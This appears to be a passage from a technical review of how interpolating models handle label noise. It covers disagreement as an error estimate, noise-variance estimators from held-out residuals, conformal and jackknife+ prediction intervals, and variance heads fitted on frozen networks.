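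The best classifier would call every cat an animal, because 70% of cats have that label. The network's predictions instead resemble random draws from the distribution of labels at each input, p(y | x). Nakkiran and Bansal found similar behaviour in kernel machines and decision trees, and proved a version of it for the one-nearest-neighbour classifier. This behaviour is also consistent with Mallinar and colleagues' finding that error rises roughly one-for-one with label noise.

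A single temperature cannot correct this. Suppose p(x) is 0.8 for half the inputs and 0.2 for the rest, and the network's predicted labels behave like random draws from p(x), all with equally large scores. A new label then matches the prediction with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Temperature scaling can calibrate the network by lowering its confidence to 0.68, but the implied variance is then 0.68 × 0.32 ≈ 0.22, while the true variance is 0.16 for every input. The extra 0.06 is the variance of p(x) among inputs with the same predicted label, which include some from each group.

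### Stored and expressed noise

Nikolaou distinguishes classifiers that repeat noise from those that merely fit it. A fitted model stores a training label if someone could recover it from the model and the training inputs, and expresses the label if it affects predictions at new inputs.

All interpolators store the same amount of label noise. In the artificial task with one informative input and 16 irrelevant ones, each label contains 0.595 bits of noise on average, so with 4,096 training cases every interpolator stores about 2,437 bits. Any measure of how much a model has memorised therefore cannot distinguish good interpolators from bad ones.

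Nikolaou measures expression by how much the predicted label at x would vary if the model were retrained on many fresh samples. This expressed information, V(x), is the entropy of the label across those samples. It is zero if every sample leads to the same label, and one bit if two labels each appear half the time.

For two classes, V(x) determines π(x), the probability that a training sample gives a label other than the most common one. If the most common label is the right one at every input, then

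excess risk = E[|2p(x) − 1| π(x)].

The factor |2p(x) − 1| is small where the classes are nearly balanced, so a wrong label there adds little to the error rate. Where the most common label is wrong, 1 − π(x) replaces π(x), and retraining on more samples and taking a majority vote makes the error permanent.

Classifiers that are indistinguishable by training error differ in expressed information. The full-depth tree expresses 0.660 bits and has an excess risk of 0.131, while the random forest expresses only 0.045 bits and has an excess risk of 0.005. Nikolaou also built a rule to store everything but express almost nothing. It returns the recorded label at a training input and otherwise takes a majority vote among training cases with the same informative value. Its excess risk was just 0.001.

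Estimating V requires comparing models trained on separate halves of the data, but no held-out labels. Nikolaou's test used 15 real datasets, three kinds of label noise and five random seeds, for a total of 225 cases with six flexible candidates each. Regret in the table is the extra error on correctly labelled test data compared with the best candidate.

| Selection rule | Held-out labels | Mean regret | Computing cost |
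|---|---|---|---|
| Error on a held-out 20% | Yes | 0.0136 | 1.0 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | Yes | 0.0098 | 1.2 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | Yes | 0.0056 | 5.0 |
| Lowest V, two separate halves | No | 0.0055 | 1.3 |
| Lowest V, five overlapping folds | No | 0.0101 | 5.1 |

The overlapping folds did worse even though they used more models. Each wrong label appears in four of the five training sets, so most of the models repeat it and agree with one another.

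The method's performance depends on which candidates are in the pool. When Nikolaou added simpler models, bringing the total to 19 candidates, the method's regret rose to 0.075, compared with 0.020 for five-fold cross-validation. A rigid model can give the same wrong label whatever the sample, which makes V small. The datasets had at most 2,000 cases, so the test does not show how well the method works for large networks. Because V depends only on labels, a model chosen this way can still give poor probabilities.

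### Disagreement between models misses the noise

Disagreement between separately trained models is a common measure of uncertainty, and some results seem to suggest that it measures total error. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights. The two networks disagreed on 30.7% of test images, close to their test error of 33.7%. Pairs that also had separate training data disagreed on 34.8%, with a test error of 33.6%.

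Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal, on average over training runs, if the networks' vote shares are calibrated. Suppose a share q of all possible training runs predicts yes at some input. Two runs then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a share q of the inputs with this vote have the label yes. A random run is wrong on these inputs with probability 1 − q and on the others with probability q, so its error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

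A benign learner breaks the calibration condition when labels are noisy. If p(x) = 0.8, nearly every run predicts yes, so q is close to 1, but only 80% of new labels are yes. The runs almost never disagree, yet each is wrong 20% of the time. Nikolaou proves that for any learner whose excess risk goes to zero, disagreement also goes to zero, so in the limit it falls short of the test error by the lowest achievable error. For one nearest neighbour trained on separate samples, disagreement and test error do become equal in large samples, because each prediction is in effect a new noisy label.

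Nikolaou measured this on the artificial task, where the lowest achievable error is 0.150, using ten trained copies of each method.

| Method | Test error | Disagreement, separate samples | Disagreement, same sample, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise, then majority vote | 0.150 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Random forest | 0.154 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.273 | 0.295 | 0.000 |
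| Single full-depth tree | 0.280 | 0.306 | 0.103 |

Disagreement between copies trained on separate samples follows the excess risk. Taking the forest's 1.4% as its error rate would be wrong by a factor of 11. Comparing copies that differ only in their random seed may not reveal even the excess risk, as with one nearest neighbour, which has no randomness of its own.

The results of Jiang and colleagues do not contradict this. CIFAR-10 has very few ambiguous labels, which makes test error and excess risk almost the same, so the experiment cannot show whether disagreement follows test error or excess risk. Kirsch and Gal (*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, 2022) add that an ensemble's calibration can worsen as disagreement rises, and that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

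Disagreement estimates the part of the total predictive variance due to uncertainty about the model, but leaves out σ²(x). A forest's individual trees can still provide an estimate of σ²(x). Each full-depth tree returns the recorded label of a training case near the new input, so the share of trees that vote yes estimates p(x) if the trees draw on many different cases. If 80% vote yes, the implied variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Retrained copies of the whole forest agree on the label because the majority vote is yes whenever that share is above one half.

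## Estimating the noise variance from data the model did not fit

When a model interpolates a continuous outcome, its training residuals are all zero, so they cannot be used to estimate the noise variance. Outcomes the model did not fit still contain all their noise. To get such outcomes, a researcher can set some cases aside before fitting, or leave each case out in turn. We assume for now that the noise variance is a constant σ².

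### Why held-out residuals err upward

Let f̂ be a model fitted without the case (x, y). The noise ε in that case is then independent of f̂, and the decomposition of test error applies:

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²].

The mean squared residual on held-out data estimates the noise variance σ² plus the excess risk, which is the squared error of the model's predicted mean. Excess risk cannot be negative, so the estimate of σ² errs upward for every model, but it is accurate when the excess risk is small. A model that overfits benignly has small excess risk, so σ² can be estimated from its held-out residuals even though its training residuals are all zero.

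The table applies the formula to models whose excess risks appeared earlier. It includes only the error from training noise, so any bias in the mean would raise the estimates further.

| Model | Excess risk | Estimated variance | Excess in the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm regression, 10,000 irrelevant features | 0.02σ² | 1.02σ² | 1% |
| Wide ReLU network, ten input dimensions (theory) | 0.1σ² | 1.10σ² | 5% |
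| Bootstrapped forest, one input | 0.46σ² | 1.46σ² | 21% |
| One nearest neighbour | σ² | 2σ² | 41% |

Sampling error is often larger than this bias. With normal noise and m held-out cases, the estimate has a standard deviation of about √(2/m) times its value, or 14% for 100 cases. Cross-validation holds out every case once, but each model trains on less data and has a somewhat larger excess risk.

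Two models trained on separate samples allow a partial correction. The corrected estimate is the average of their mean squared residuals on new cases, minus half the mean squared difference between their predictions. The subtraction removes the variance of the fitted models, so the estimate has expectation σ² plus the squared bias. If the squared residuals of two bus models average 75 squared minutes and their predictions differ by 4 minutes (root mean square), the corrected estimate is 75 − 4²/2 = 67 squared minutes.

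All of this depends on the held-out noise being independent of the training noise. If a dataset contains the same trip twice, an interpolator can reproduce the held-out copy exactly, and the estimate can fall below σ².

### Leaving out one case without refitting

For the minimum-norm interpolator, one matrix inversion gives all n leave-one-out residuals. Let G be the inverse of XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between training inputs. The model fitted without case i predicts y_i with a weighted sum of the other outcomes, Σ_{j≠i} w_ij y_j. By the standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks, row i of G is G_ii times a row with 1 in position i and −w_ij elsewhere. Multiplying by the outcomes gives

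(Gy)_i = G_ii (y_i − Σ_{j≠i} w_ij y_j),

so the vector of held-out residuals is

ε̃ = [diag(G)]⁻¹Gy.

Suppose two cases have input vectors of length 1 with inner product 0.2, and their outcomes are 5 and 3. A model fitted without the first case predicts 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for it, so the residual is 4.4. The formula gives the same residual because (Gy)₁ is 4.4/0.96 and G₁₁ is 1/0.96, and dividing the first by the second gives 4.4. The algebra also works for kernel interpolators, with the kernel matrix K in place of XXᵀ.

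Hastie and colleagues had found this formula as a limit of ridge regression. Shen and colleagues derive it directly, by showing that dropping a case projects the full coefficient vector onto the span of the remaining inputs. They then build a variance estimator from the residuals:

σ̂² = Σ_i ε̃_i² / Σ_i (1 + Σ_{j≠i} w_ij²).

The denominator is the sum of squared entries of [diag(G)]⁻¹G. It is also the expected numerator when the outcomes are pure noise with variance 1. Dividing by it instead of n therefore removes the variance of the leave-one-out models, and only their bias remains. If b_i is the bias of the held-out prediction for case i,

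E[σ̂²] = σ² + Σ_i b_i² / Σ_i (1 + Σ_{j≠i} w_ij²).

The result assumes fixed inputs, a linear conditional mean, and uncorrelated noise with constant variance. With fewer features than cases, the same construction uses the matrix I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ in place of G. The biases b_i are then zero, so the estimator is unbiased. With more features than cases, the model fitted without case i cannot estimate the signal in directions outside the span of the other inputs. Any signal there goes into the residual, so the estimate is too large on average.

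### How large the bias is in simulations

Shen and colleagues simulated training sets of 25 to 175 cases with 200 features, a true coefficient vector of length 1 and noise variance 1. When the features were independent standard normals, the estimates were consistently too high. A rough calculation for this design gives an upward bias of (1 − n/p)², which is 0.77 for 25 cases, 0.25 for 100 and 0.02 for 175. The mean of the squared outcomes, a much cruder estimate, would be too high by 1 at every sample size.

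The average bias also stayed close to zero in a second design, called spiked, where the inputs vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the design has so little signal that even the mean of the squared outcomes would estimate the noise variance almost correctly. As Shen and colleagues define the spiked inputs, each case has a squared length of roughly 1 spread over 200 features, so the signal has a variance of only about 0.01, compared with 1 in the standard normal design.

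They also used σ̂² to form 90% confidence intervals for the conditional mean at a new input.

| Training cases | Standard normal features: coverage | Average length | Spiked features: coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64.4% | 1.6 | 88.6% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 84.9% | 3.6 | 89.5% | 2.9 |
| 175 | 86.9% | 8.4 | 90.6% | 3.9 |
| 200 | 85.9% | 110 | 89.9% | 4.3 |

With standard normal features, the intervals contain the true mean too rarely, even though σ̂² is too large. Their width accounts for the variance of the fitted model but not for its bias, which is large when 200 coefficients are estimated from 25 cases. With 200 cases, the model is at the interpolation threshold, and the intervals become too wide to be useful.

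### The model with 10,000 irrelevant features

In the example with 100 cases, one useful feature with coefficient θ and 10,000 weak irrelevant features, the noise adds 0.02σ² to the prediction error and the distortion of the signal adds 0.0001θ². The mean squared held-out residual is therefore about 1.02σ² + 0.0001θ². Dividing by the denominator removes the extra 0.02σ², so the expected estimate is about σ² + 0.0001θ². Even if the signal had 100 times the variance of the noise, the bias would be only 1%, far below the sampling error of 14%.

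With 200 irrelevant features of the same total variance, fitting the noise doubles the prediction error, and the mean squared held-out residual is about 2σ². The estimator of Shen and colleagues corrects this too, because the extra error comes from the variance of the fitted model, not from bias. But the estimate becomes less precise, with its standard deviation rising from 0.14σ² to about 0.33σ² by a large-sample approximation for normal noise.

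The correction fails if the irrelevant features are numerous and have high variance. When each of the 10,000 has variance 1, the useful coefficient shrinks to 1% of its true value, and almost all the signal remains in the held-out residuals. The expected estimate is then about σ² + 0.98θ², or nearly 2σ² if signal and noise have equal variance.

### Leaving some coefficients out of the penalty

This shrinkage can affect even the intercept if the minimum-norm rule includes it among the coefficients to keep small. Yang and Shen (2024), in *Algebraic and Statistical Properties of the Partially Regularized Ordinary Least Squares Interpolator*, study exact fits that minimise the squared coefficients of most features but do not restrict a chosen few, such as the intercept or a treatment indicator. They derive three variance estimators for this case, all biased upward.

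One estimator uses leave-one-out residuals, as before. Another is useless when the intercept is the only free coefficient, because it then equals n times the squared average outcome, and its bias can grow in proportion to n. The recommended estimator divides the sum of squared penalised coefficients by a factor that depends only on the features.

This last estimator calculates the noise variance from the coefficients that the interpolator used to fit the noise. In the 10,000-feature example, if the useful coefficient is unpenalised, the squared coefficients of the irrelevant features add up to about 99σ². Dividing by the factor, which is about 99, gives σ². If the penalised features also carry signal, their coefficients include that signal as well as noise, and the estimate is too large.

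Yang and Shen compared the estimators on 80 cases with 100 coefficients, raising the intercept from 1 to 10. With standard normal features, the bias of the fully penalised estimator grew markedly with the intercept, while the bias of the two partially penalised ones stayed near zero. It is therefore better to leave the intercept unpenalised when using leave-one-out residuals to estimate noise.

### Out-of-bag residuals from forests

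A bootstrapped forest supplies held-out predictions without extra fitting, because each training case is left out of the fitting of about 37% of the trees. Ramosaj and Pauly (2018), in *Consistent Estimation of Residual Variance with Random Forest Out-Of-Bag Errors*, estimate σ² by the sample variance of the out-of-bag residuals. They prove that the estimate converges to σ² if the noise variance is constant and the forest's excess risk goes to zero. The proof uses the decomposition above, and they note that the argument extends to other methods whose held-out predictions are independent of the held-out noise.

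The condition on the excess risk is the hardest to meet. One cited result covers forests grown on subsamples of size a_n, drawn without replacement, when the inputs are uniform, the noise is normal and the conditional mean is a sum of functions of single inputs. The number of leaves t_n must grow slowly enough that t_n(log a_n)⁹/a_n goes to zero. For a subsample of a million cases, (log a_n)⁹ is about 18 billion, so the condition is relevant only to far larger subsamples and does not help in choosing the number of leaves.

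If overfitting is tempered, the out-of-bag estimate converges to the wrong value. For the one-input forest with bootstrap samples and one case per leaf, it tends to 1.46σ². An estimate from the same forest's training residuals would be about 0.135 times as large, or 0.20σ².

Ramosaj and Pauly also analyse a correction for finite samples, proposed in earlier work:

1. Simulate new outcomes by adding random noise, with the estimated variance, to the out-of-bag predictions.
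2. Put these outcomes into the leaves of the existing trees and recompute the out-of-bag predictions.
3. Subtract the mean squared change in the predictions from the variance estimate.

The corrected estimate also provably converges to σ² if the trees use subsamples drawn without replacement and a_n²/n goes to zero, where a_n is the subsample size and n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, that suggests subsamples of well under 100 cases.

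The correction can subtract too much when the excess risk is large, because it simulates noise with the inflated variance. In the one-input bootstrapped forest, which the theorem does not cover, step 3 subtracts at least 0.46 × 1.46σ² = 0.67σ² and leaves at most 0.79σ². A faster version multiplies the original estimate by 1 − 1/a_n², which lowers it by only 0.01% with subsamples of 100 cases.

### Refitting after variable selection

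Linear models that first select a few features can underestimate the noise variance even when they don't interpolate the data. Fan, Guo and Hao (2010), in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, attribute this to chance correlations between irrelevant features and the noise. With 1,000 irrelevant features and 50 cases, the feature most correlated with the noise has a correlation of roughly 0.5 with it, so a regression on that feature alone appears to explain about a quarter of the noise variance. The usual division by n − p corrects for the number of selected features but not for the search that found them, just as counting leaves in the three-case tree did not correct for the search for the best split.

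Refitted cross-validation separates the search from the estimate:

1. Split the data into two halves at random.
2. Select features on one half.
3. Discard the fitted coefficients, and run ordinary least squares with the selected features on the other half.
4. Divide the residual sum of squares by the number of cases in that half minus the number of features.
5. Exchange the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

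A feature that matched the noise in one half of the data is an irrelevant feature in the other half. It uses up one degree of freedom, which step 4 accounts for. The method uses training residuals from the second half rather than errors in predicting held-out outcomes, so the estimate is not necessarily too high.

The table gives average estimates when the outcomes are pure noise with variance 1 and there are 1,000 irrelevant features. Screening selects the five features most correlated with the outcome. The lasso is a regression that penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero.

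| Method | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional mean known | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Screening, same data for both steps | 0.512 | 0.686 | 0.808 |
| Screening, refitted cross-validation | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| Lasso, same data for both steps | 0.649 | 0.744 | 0.804 |
| Lasso, refitted cross-validation | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.986 |

Splitting the data reduces precision only slightly here. With 50 cases, the standard error was 0.211 after screening, compared with 0.176 when the true mean was known. With 200 cases, the two were almost equal. Fan and colleagues prove that in large samples the estimator is as precise as one that uses the true conditional mean.

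The proof requires that the selected set almost certainly contains every relevant feature, that this set is small compared with the sample size, and that its features are not too strongly correlated. If selection misses a relevant feature and the selected ones cannot account for its effect, the noise estimate includes the missing signal. The method therefore suits problems where few features matter, rather than those where thousands each contribute a little, because no small set could contain them all.

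### Differences between neighbouring outcomes

It is also possible to estimate σ² without fitting the mean. If two trips leave at almost the same time, their conditional means nearly cancel in the difference between their durations, while their noise does not:

E[½(y_{i+1} − y_i)²] = σ² + ½(f(x_{i+1}) − f(x_i))².

An estimator John Rice proposed in 1984 sorts the cases by input and averages half the squared difference between each case and the next. Suppose five consecutive trips around 8:00 took 35, 47, 38, 44 and 36 minutes. The differences are 12, −9, 6 and −8, their squares add up to 325, and the estimate is 325/8, or about 41 squared minutes. The true value is 64, but four differences give only a very rough estimate.

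The held-out mean squared error of one nearest neighbour is about 2σ², because each prediction error is the difference between two noisy outcomes with nearly equal means. A rule that overfits badly can therefore still yield a good variance estimate when we know the factor by which its error exceeds σ².

The method requires independent noise and a mean that changes little between neighbours. If the mean falls steadily by 15 minutes over 300 trips, the bias is about 0.001 squared minutes, and a single sudden drop of 15 minutes adds only about 0.4. With normal noise, the estimator needs about 50% more cases to be as precise as one that uses the true mean. Having many inputs is a more serious problem. With ten inputs and 1,000 cases, the nearest neighbour is typically about half the width of the input range away, so the difference between neighbouring outcomes reflects a change in the mean as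 well as noise.

### Moment methods for more features than cases

In a linear model, certain averages of the data have expectations that depend only on σ² and the total signal variance τ². Lee Dicker used two such averages to solve for both. Suppose the p features are independent standard normal variables and τ² is the sum of squared true coefficients. Then

E‖y‖² = n(σ² + τ²),

E‖Xᵀy‖² = npσ² + n(n + p + 1)τ².

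The second quantity measures how strongly the features covary with the outcomes, and it gives more weight to signal than to noise. Solving the two equations for σ² gives an unbiased estimator:

σ̂² = [(n + p + 1)‖y‖² − ‖Xᵀy‖²] / [n(n + 1)].

With 100 cases, 200 features and ‖y‖² = 200, the average squared response is 2. If ‖Xᵀy‖² is 50,100, the estimated noise variance is (301 × 200 − 50,100)/10,100 = 1, which is half the variation. If ‖Xᵀy‖² is 40,000, the estimate is 2, which is all of it.

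No feature selection takes place, and any number of coefficients may be nonzero. But the features must have a known covariance matrix, so that one can first transform them to be uncorrelated with equal variance, and the exact formula also needs them to be normal. For normal noise, the variance of σ̂² is approximately

(2/n)[σ⁴ + τ⁴ + (p/n)(σ² + τ²)²].

With σ² = τ² = 1 in the example, the unbiased estimator has a standard deviation of 0.45. The leave-one-out estimator has an upward bias of about 0.25 in this design, so the unbiased estimator is not clearly better with only 100 cases. In the model with 10,000 irrelevant features, the unbiased estimator's standard deviation would be about 2.8σ² when signal and noise have equal variance, which is too imprecise to be useful. The transformation to equal variances removes the difference in strength between one feature and the rest, which the minimum-norm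 interpolator relies on.

Lucas Janson, Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès developed a related method called EigenPrism. It rotates the outcomes into n uncorrelated directions, so that the expected square in direction i is σ² + λ_iτ², where λ_i is known from the features. It then takes a weighted sum of the squares, with weights that add up to one and cancel the signal. With two directions and λ equal to 2 and 1, the weights are −1 and 2:

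−(σ² + 2τ²) + 2(σ² + τ²) = σ².

With more directions, many sets of weights would work, and EigenPrism chooses weights that keep the sampling error small. It too assumes normal features with a known covariance matrix. If the λ_i are nearly equal, as they are when p is much larger than n, cancelling the signal requires very large weights, which amplify the sampling error.

### Intervals with guaranteed average coverage

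Someone who needs a margin of error for new outcomes can get one from held-out residuals without estimating σ². Split conformal prediction fits a model on one part of the data and computes the absolute residuals on the other m cases. For coverage of 1 − α, let q be the residual with rank (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The interval is

f̂(x) ± q.

With 99 held-out trips and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest residual. If the held-out trips and the new trip are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new trip's residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore no larger than q with probability at least 90%. The argument requires no assumption about the model, so it holds even for an interpolator, whose training residuals would give intervals of zero width.

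Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for fitting. The jackknife avoids this by fitting f̂ to all n cases and taking q from the leave-one-out residuals. But in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) construct a method whose fits to n cases are always worse than its fits to n − 1, so the jackknife intervals never contain the new outcome. They also report very poor coverage in a less artificial setting, least squares when the number of features is close to the number of cases.

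Their alternative, the jackknife+, replaces the full model's prediction at x with the leave-one-out predictions. It computes f̂₋ᵢ(x) − |ε̃_i| and f̂₋ᵢ(x) + |ε̃_i| for every i, then takes roughly the α quantile of the lower values and the 1 − α quantile of the upper ones. The interval widens if removing one case changes the prediction a lot. For exchangeable data and any fitting method that ignores the order of the cases, coverage is at least 1 − 2α, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed at least 80% coverage. Barber and colleagues construct an example with coverage close to this limit, but in practice they usually see coverage near 1 − α. A version that uses the lowest and highest leave-one-out predictions guarantees 1 − α but is generally too wide. For networks, where refitting n times is impractical, a K-fold version needs only K fits and guarantees at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n).

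The minimum-norm interpolator needs no refits for the jackknife+ either. Shen and colleagues show that

f̂₋ᵢ(x) = f̂(x) − w_i(x)ε̃_i,

where w_i(x) is the weight of outcome i in the full model's prediction at x. In the 10,000-feature example, a typical weight is about 0.014, so removing a case with a residual of σ moves the prediction by about 0.014σ. The jackknife and jackknife+ intervals are then almost identical.

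The plain jackknife only needs the predictions to be stable, not the coefficients. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that changing one training case can noticeably change a benign interpolator, mostly in directions that have little effect on average prediction error. In the same example, removing a case with residual σ moves the coefficient vector by about σ but hardly changes predictions at typical new inputs.

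Much of the evidence for linear models with many features concerns regularised fits or limits in large samples. *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* (2016) proves that leave-one-out intervals reach their nominal coverage in large samples, even as the number of features grows with the sample. Under stricter assumptions, more accurate predictors also give shorter intervals. For regularised models with no exact shortcut for computing leave-one-out fits, *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) builds jackknife+ intervals from approximate fits and bounds how much the approximation affects coverage. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested ridge regression on 100 training cases with up to 500 features, and coverage stayed at about 90%. The ridge penalty was 1, so the model did not interpolate exactly,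 but the split conformal guarantee would also hold if it did.

The width of a conformal interval reflects the model's errors as well as the noise, so it is not an estimate of σ. A wide interval may result from either noisy data or a poor model. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026), which studies ridge regression forecasts of dynamical systems, divides the errors behind a conformal interval into observation noise, estimation variance and ridge bias. A Bayesian interval around the same forecast includes the noise and the uncertainty about the coefficients, so neither type is always wider.

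The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. Suppose half the bus trips leave at 8:00, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, and half at 22:00, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Even if the model predicts the mean perfectly, the noise is normal and there are plenty of held-out trips, the 90% interval extends about 10.3 minutes either side of the prediction at both times. It contains 80% of the 8:00 trips and practically all of the 22:00 trips.

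## Estimating a variance that changes with the input

Averaging the squared held-out residuals estimates the noise variance when it is constant. If the variance changes with the input, we need a second regression to learn σ²(x), with the squared residuals as outcomes. These outcomes are very noisy. With normal noise and a known mean, each has a standard deviation of √2 times σ²(x), so estimating the variance at x to within 20% takes about 50 cases with inputs similar to x.

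As before, squared held-out residuals average the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. Both can now change with x, and the second regression estimates only their sum. The earlier bus model averages all trips within five minutes of the time in question, with 32 trips near 8:00 and two near 22:00. Its squared training residuals averaged 62 and 2 squared minutes, when the true variances are 64 and 4. Squared held-out residuals average 64 × 33/32 = 66 and 4 × 3/2 = 6. At 22:00, the held-out estimate is therefore 50% too high, whereas the training estimate was 50% too low. A prediction interval should include the extra 2 because it has to allow for errors in the predicted mean, so the excess is a mistake only if the aim is to estimate σ²(x) itself.

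### How a rough mean limits the variance estimate

Wang, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of mean on variance function estimation in nonparametric regression*, worked out how much an unknown mean limits even the best variance estimate when there is one evenly spaced input. Their estimator takes half the squared difference between neighbouring outcomes, as Rice's does, but smooths these values over x instead of averaging them all:

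σ̂²(x) = ½ Σ_i K_i(x)(y_i − y_{i+1})²,

where the weights K_i(x) add up to one and are largest for cases near x.

Suppose f changes by at most a constant times |x − x′|^α between two inputs, so a small α means a rough function. Neighbouring inputs are 1/n apart, so changes in the mean add at most a constant times n^(−2α) to the estimate, or n^(−4α) to its squared error. If σ²(x) has β derivatives, smoothing adds the usual n^(−2β/(2β+1)) to the squared error. Wang and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst-case rate than the larger of these two terms. For β = 2, the roughness of the mean affects the rate only if α is below 1/5.

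The more common method smooths the squared residuals from the most accurate available estimate of the mean. For β = 2, it reaches the best rate only if α is at least 1/3. The most accurate estimate of the mean balances bias against variance, but its variance is easier to correct in the second step. Its bias enters the squared residuals, and smoothing them does not remove it. Taking differences amounts to predicting each outcome y_i with its neighbour, y_{i+1}. This prediction has almost no bias but doubles the expected squared residual, which the factor of ½ corrects. Wang and colleagues exclude one unbiased estimate of the mean, f̂(x_i) = y_i, as useless for this purpose, and this is what an interpolator predicts at its training inputs.

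In their simulations the true variance was (x − ½)² + ½. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated variance function.

| Conditional mean | Smoothed squared residuals | Smoothed squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| ¾ sin(10πx) | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| ¾ sin(20πx) | 0.084 | 0.004 |
| ¾ sin(40πx) | 0.084 | 0.003 |

The sine curves have a variance of about 0.28. A method that missed them completely would count that variance as noise and have a squared error of 0.28², or about 0.08, so the residual method seems to have missed them almost completely.

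Irregular spacing can help because some pairs of cases are much closer than average. For a constant variance and randomly placed inputs, *Optimal estimation of variance in nonparametric regression with random design* (2019) derives a best rate for squared error of n^(−8α/(4α+1)), or 1/n if that is larger. With α = 1/8, the squared error falls as n^(−2/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for even spacing. But when there are many input variables, even the closest pairs are usually far apart, and the variance estimate must rely on a fitted mean.

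### Variance heads on a frozen network

Jordahn and colleagues leave the mean as it is and learn the variance afterwards, from held-out data:

1. Train a network to predict the mean, using squared error, and then freeze its weights.
2. Run the held-out cases through it and record the output z_l(x) of each layer l.
3. For each layer, fit a linear variance head, σ_l²(x) = softplus(w_lᵀz_l(x)), by minimising the Gaussian loss on the held-out cases. The function softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) keeps the variance positive.
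4. Predict with an equal mixture of normal distributions, one per layer, all centred on the network's predicted mean. The variance of the mixture is the average of the σ_l²(x).

In 1994, Nix and Weigend fitted a variance network on held-out data, on top of a small mean network. In deep networks, the last layers may discard information that matters for the noise but not for the mean, and using every layer is meant to address this.

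The main test used ten properties of small molecules from QM9, with 110,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Three other datasets covered ages estimated from photographs, Californian house prices and the release years of songs. The competing methods trained the mean and variance together, then multiplied all their variances by one constant, chosen using the same held-out cases. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data for seven of the 13 targets (lower is better).

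| Target | Constant variance | Gaussian loss | β-NLL | Faithful | Variance heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Highest occupied orbital | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy at 0 K | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Free energy | −2.74 | −2.84 | −2.90 | −1.48 | −3.16 |
| Age | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
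| House prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Release year | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The variance heads had the best score on ten of the 13 targets, though often by a small margin. The large gains were on four closely related energies. For internal energy at 0 K, the best competitor, a natural-parameter method, scored −2.98, and the variance heads gave the true outcomes a density about 1.6 times as high on a typical case. The jointly trained networks predicted nearly the same variance for every molecule on these energies.

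Freezing the mean is a problem when the mean-only network predicts poorly, because a variance head can estimate the size of the network's errors but cannot correct them. On polarisability, the mean-only network had an average absolute error of 0.077, compared with 0.043 for β-NLL, and its results varied a lot across three training runs. On house prices, both β-NLL and the faithful scheme did better than the variance heads.

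### Older methods recover after one correction

The competitors did this well only because of the held-out constant. The next table gives their scores before and after that correction.

| Target | Gaussian loss, before | After | β-NLL, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest occupied orbital | 281 | −1.94 | 62.0 | −1.92 |
| Internal energy at 0 K | 28.5 | −2.93 | 30.1 | −2.86 |
| Age | 27.4 | 3.37 | 12.1 | 3.32 |
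| House prices | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Release year | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.35 |

A score of 281 means, by a calculation from the two scores, that the predicted variances were roughly 570 times too small on average and the standard deviations about 24 times too small. Yet the collapsed variances were often still larger where the errors were larger, so multiplying them all by a single number was enough to make them useful. The correction mattered much less for house prices and release years. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that early stopping ended training on these datasets before the networks reached interpolation.

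A more flexible correction did not generally help. Replacing the constant with an arbitrary increasing function of the predicted variance raised the Gaussian-loss network's score for age from 3.37 to 3.86, probably because the function overfitted the held-out data.

### Which layers, and how many held-out cases

Heads on the last layer were unreliable. For internal energy at 0 K, a head on the third of five layers scored −3.37 and a head on the last scored −0.84, with large differences between runs. The last layer usually still contained the information, but a linear head could not extract it. A small nonlinear network fitted to the last layer closed the gap on ten of the 13 targets if its penalty was well chosen. It failed to close the gap only for age and one of the energies, which is consistent with a real loss of information.

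A more flexible variance model was risky because it could overfit the held-out squared residuals, just as a flexible mean model can overfit the training outcomes. For internal energy at 0 K, a nonlinear head on all the layers together scored 6.3 with a weak penalty and −1.7 with the best penalty, while the average of linear heads stayed near −3.46 over a wide range of penalties.

For internal energy at room temperature, the linear heads beat the jointly trained networks even when fitted on only 200 held-out cases, about 0.2% of the size of the training set. Few heads on single layers were as robust, so the averaging seems to matter.

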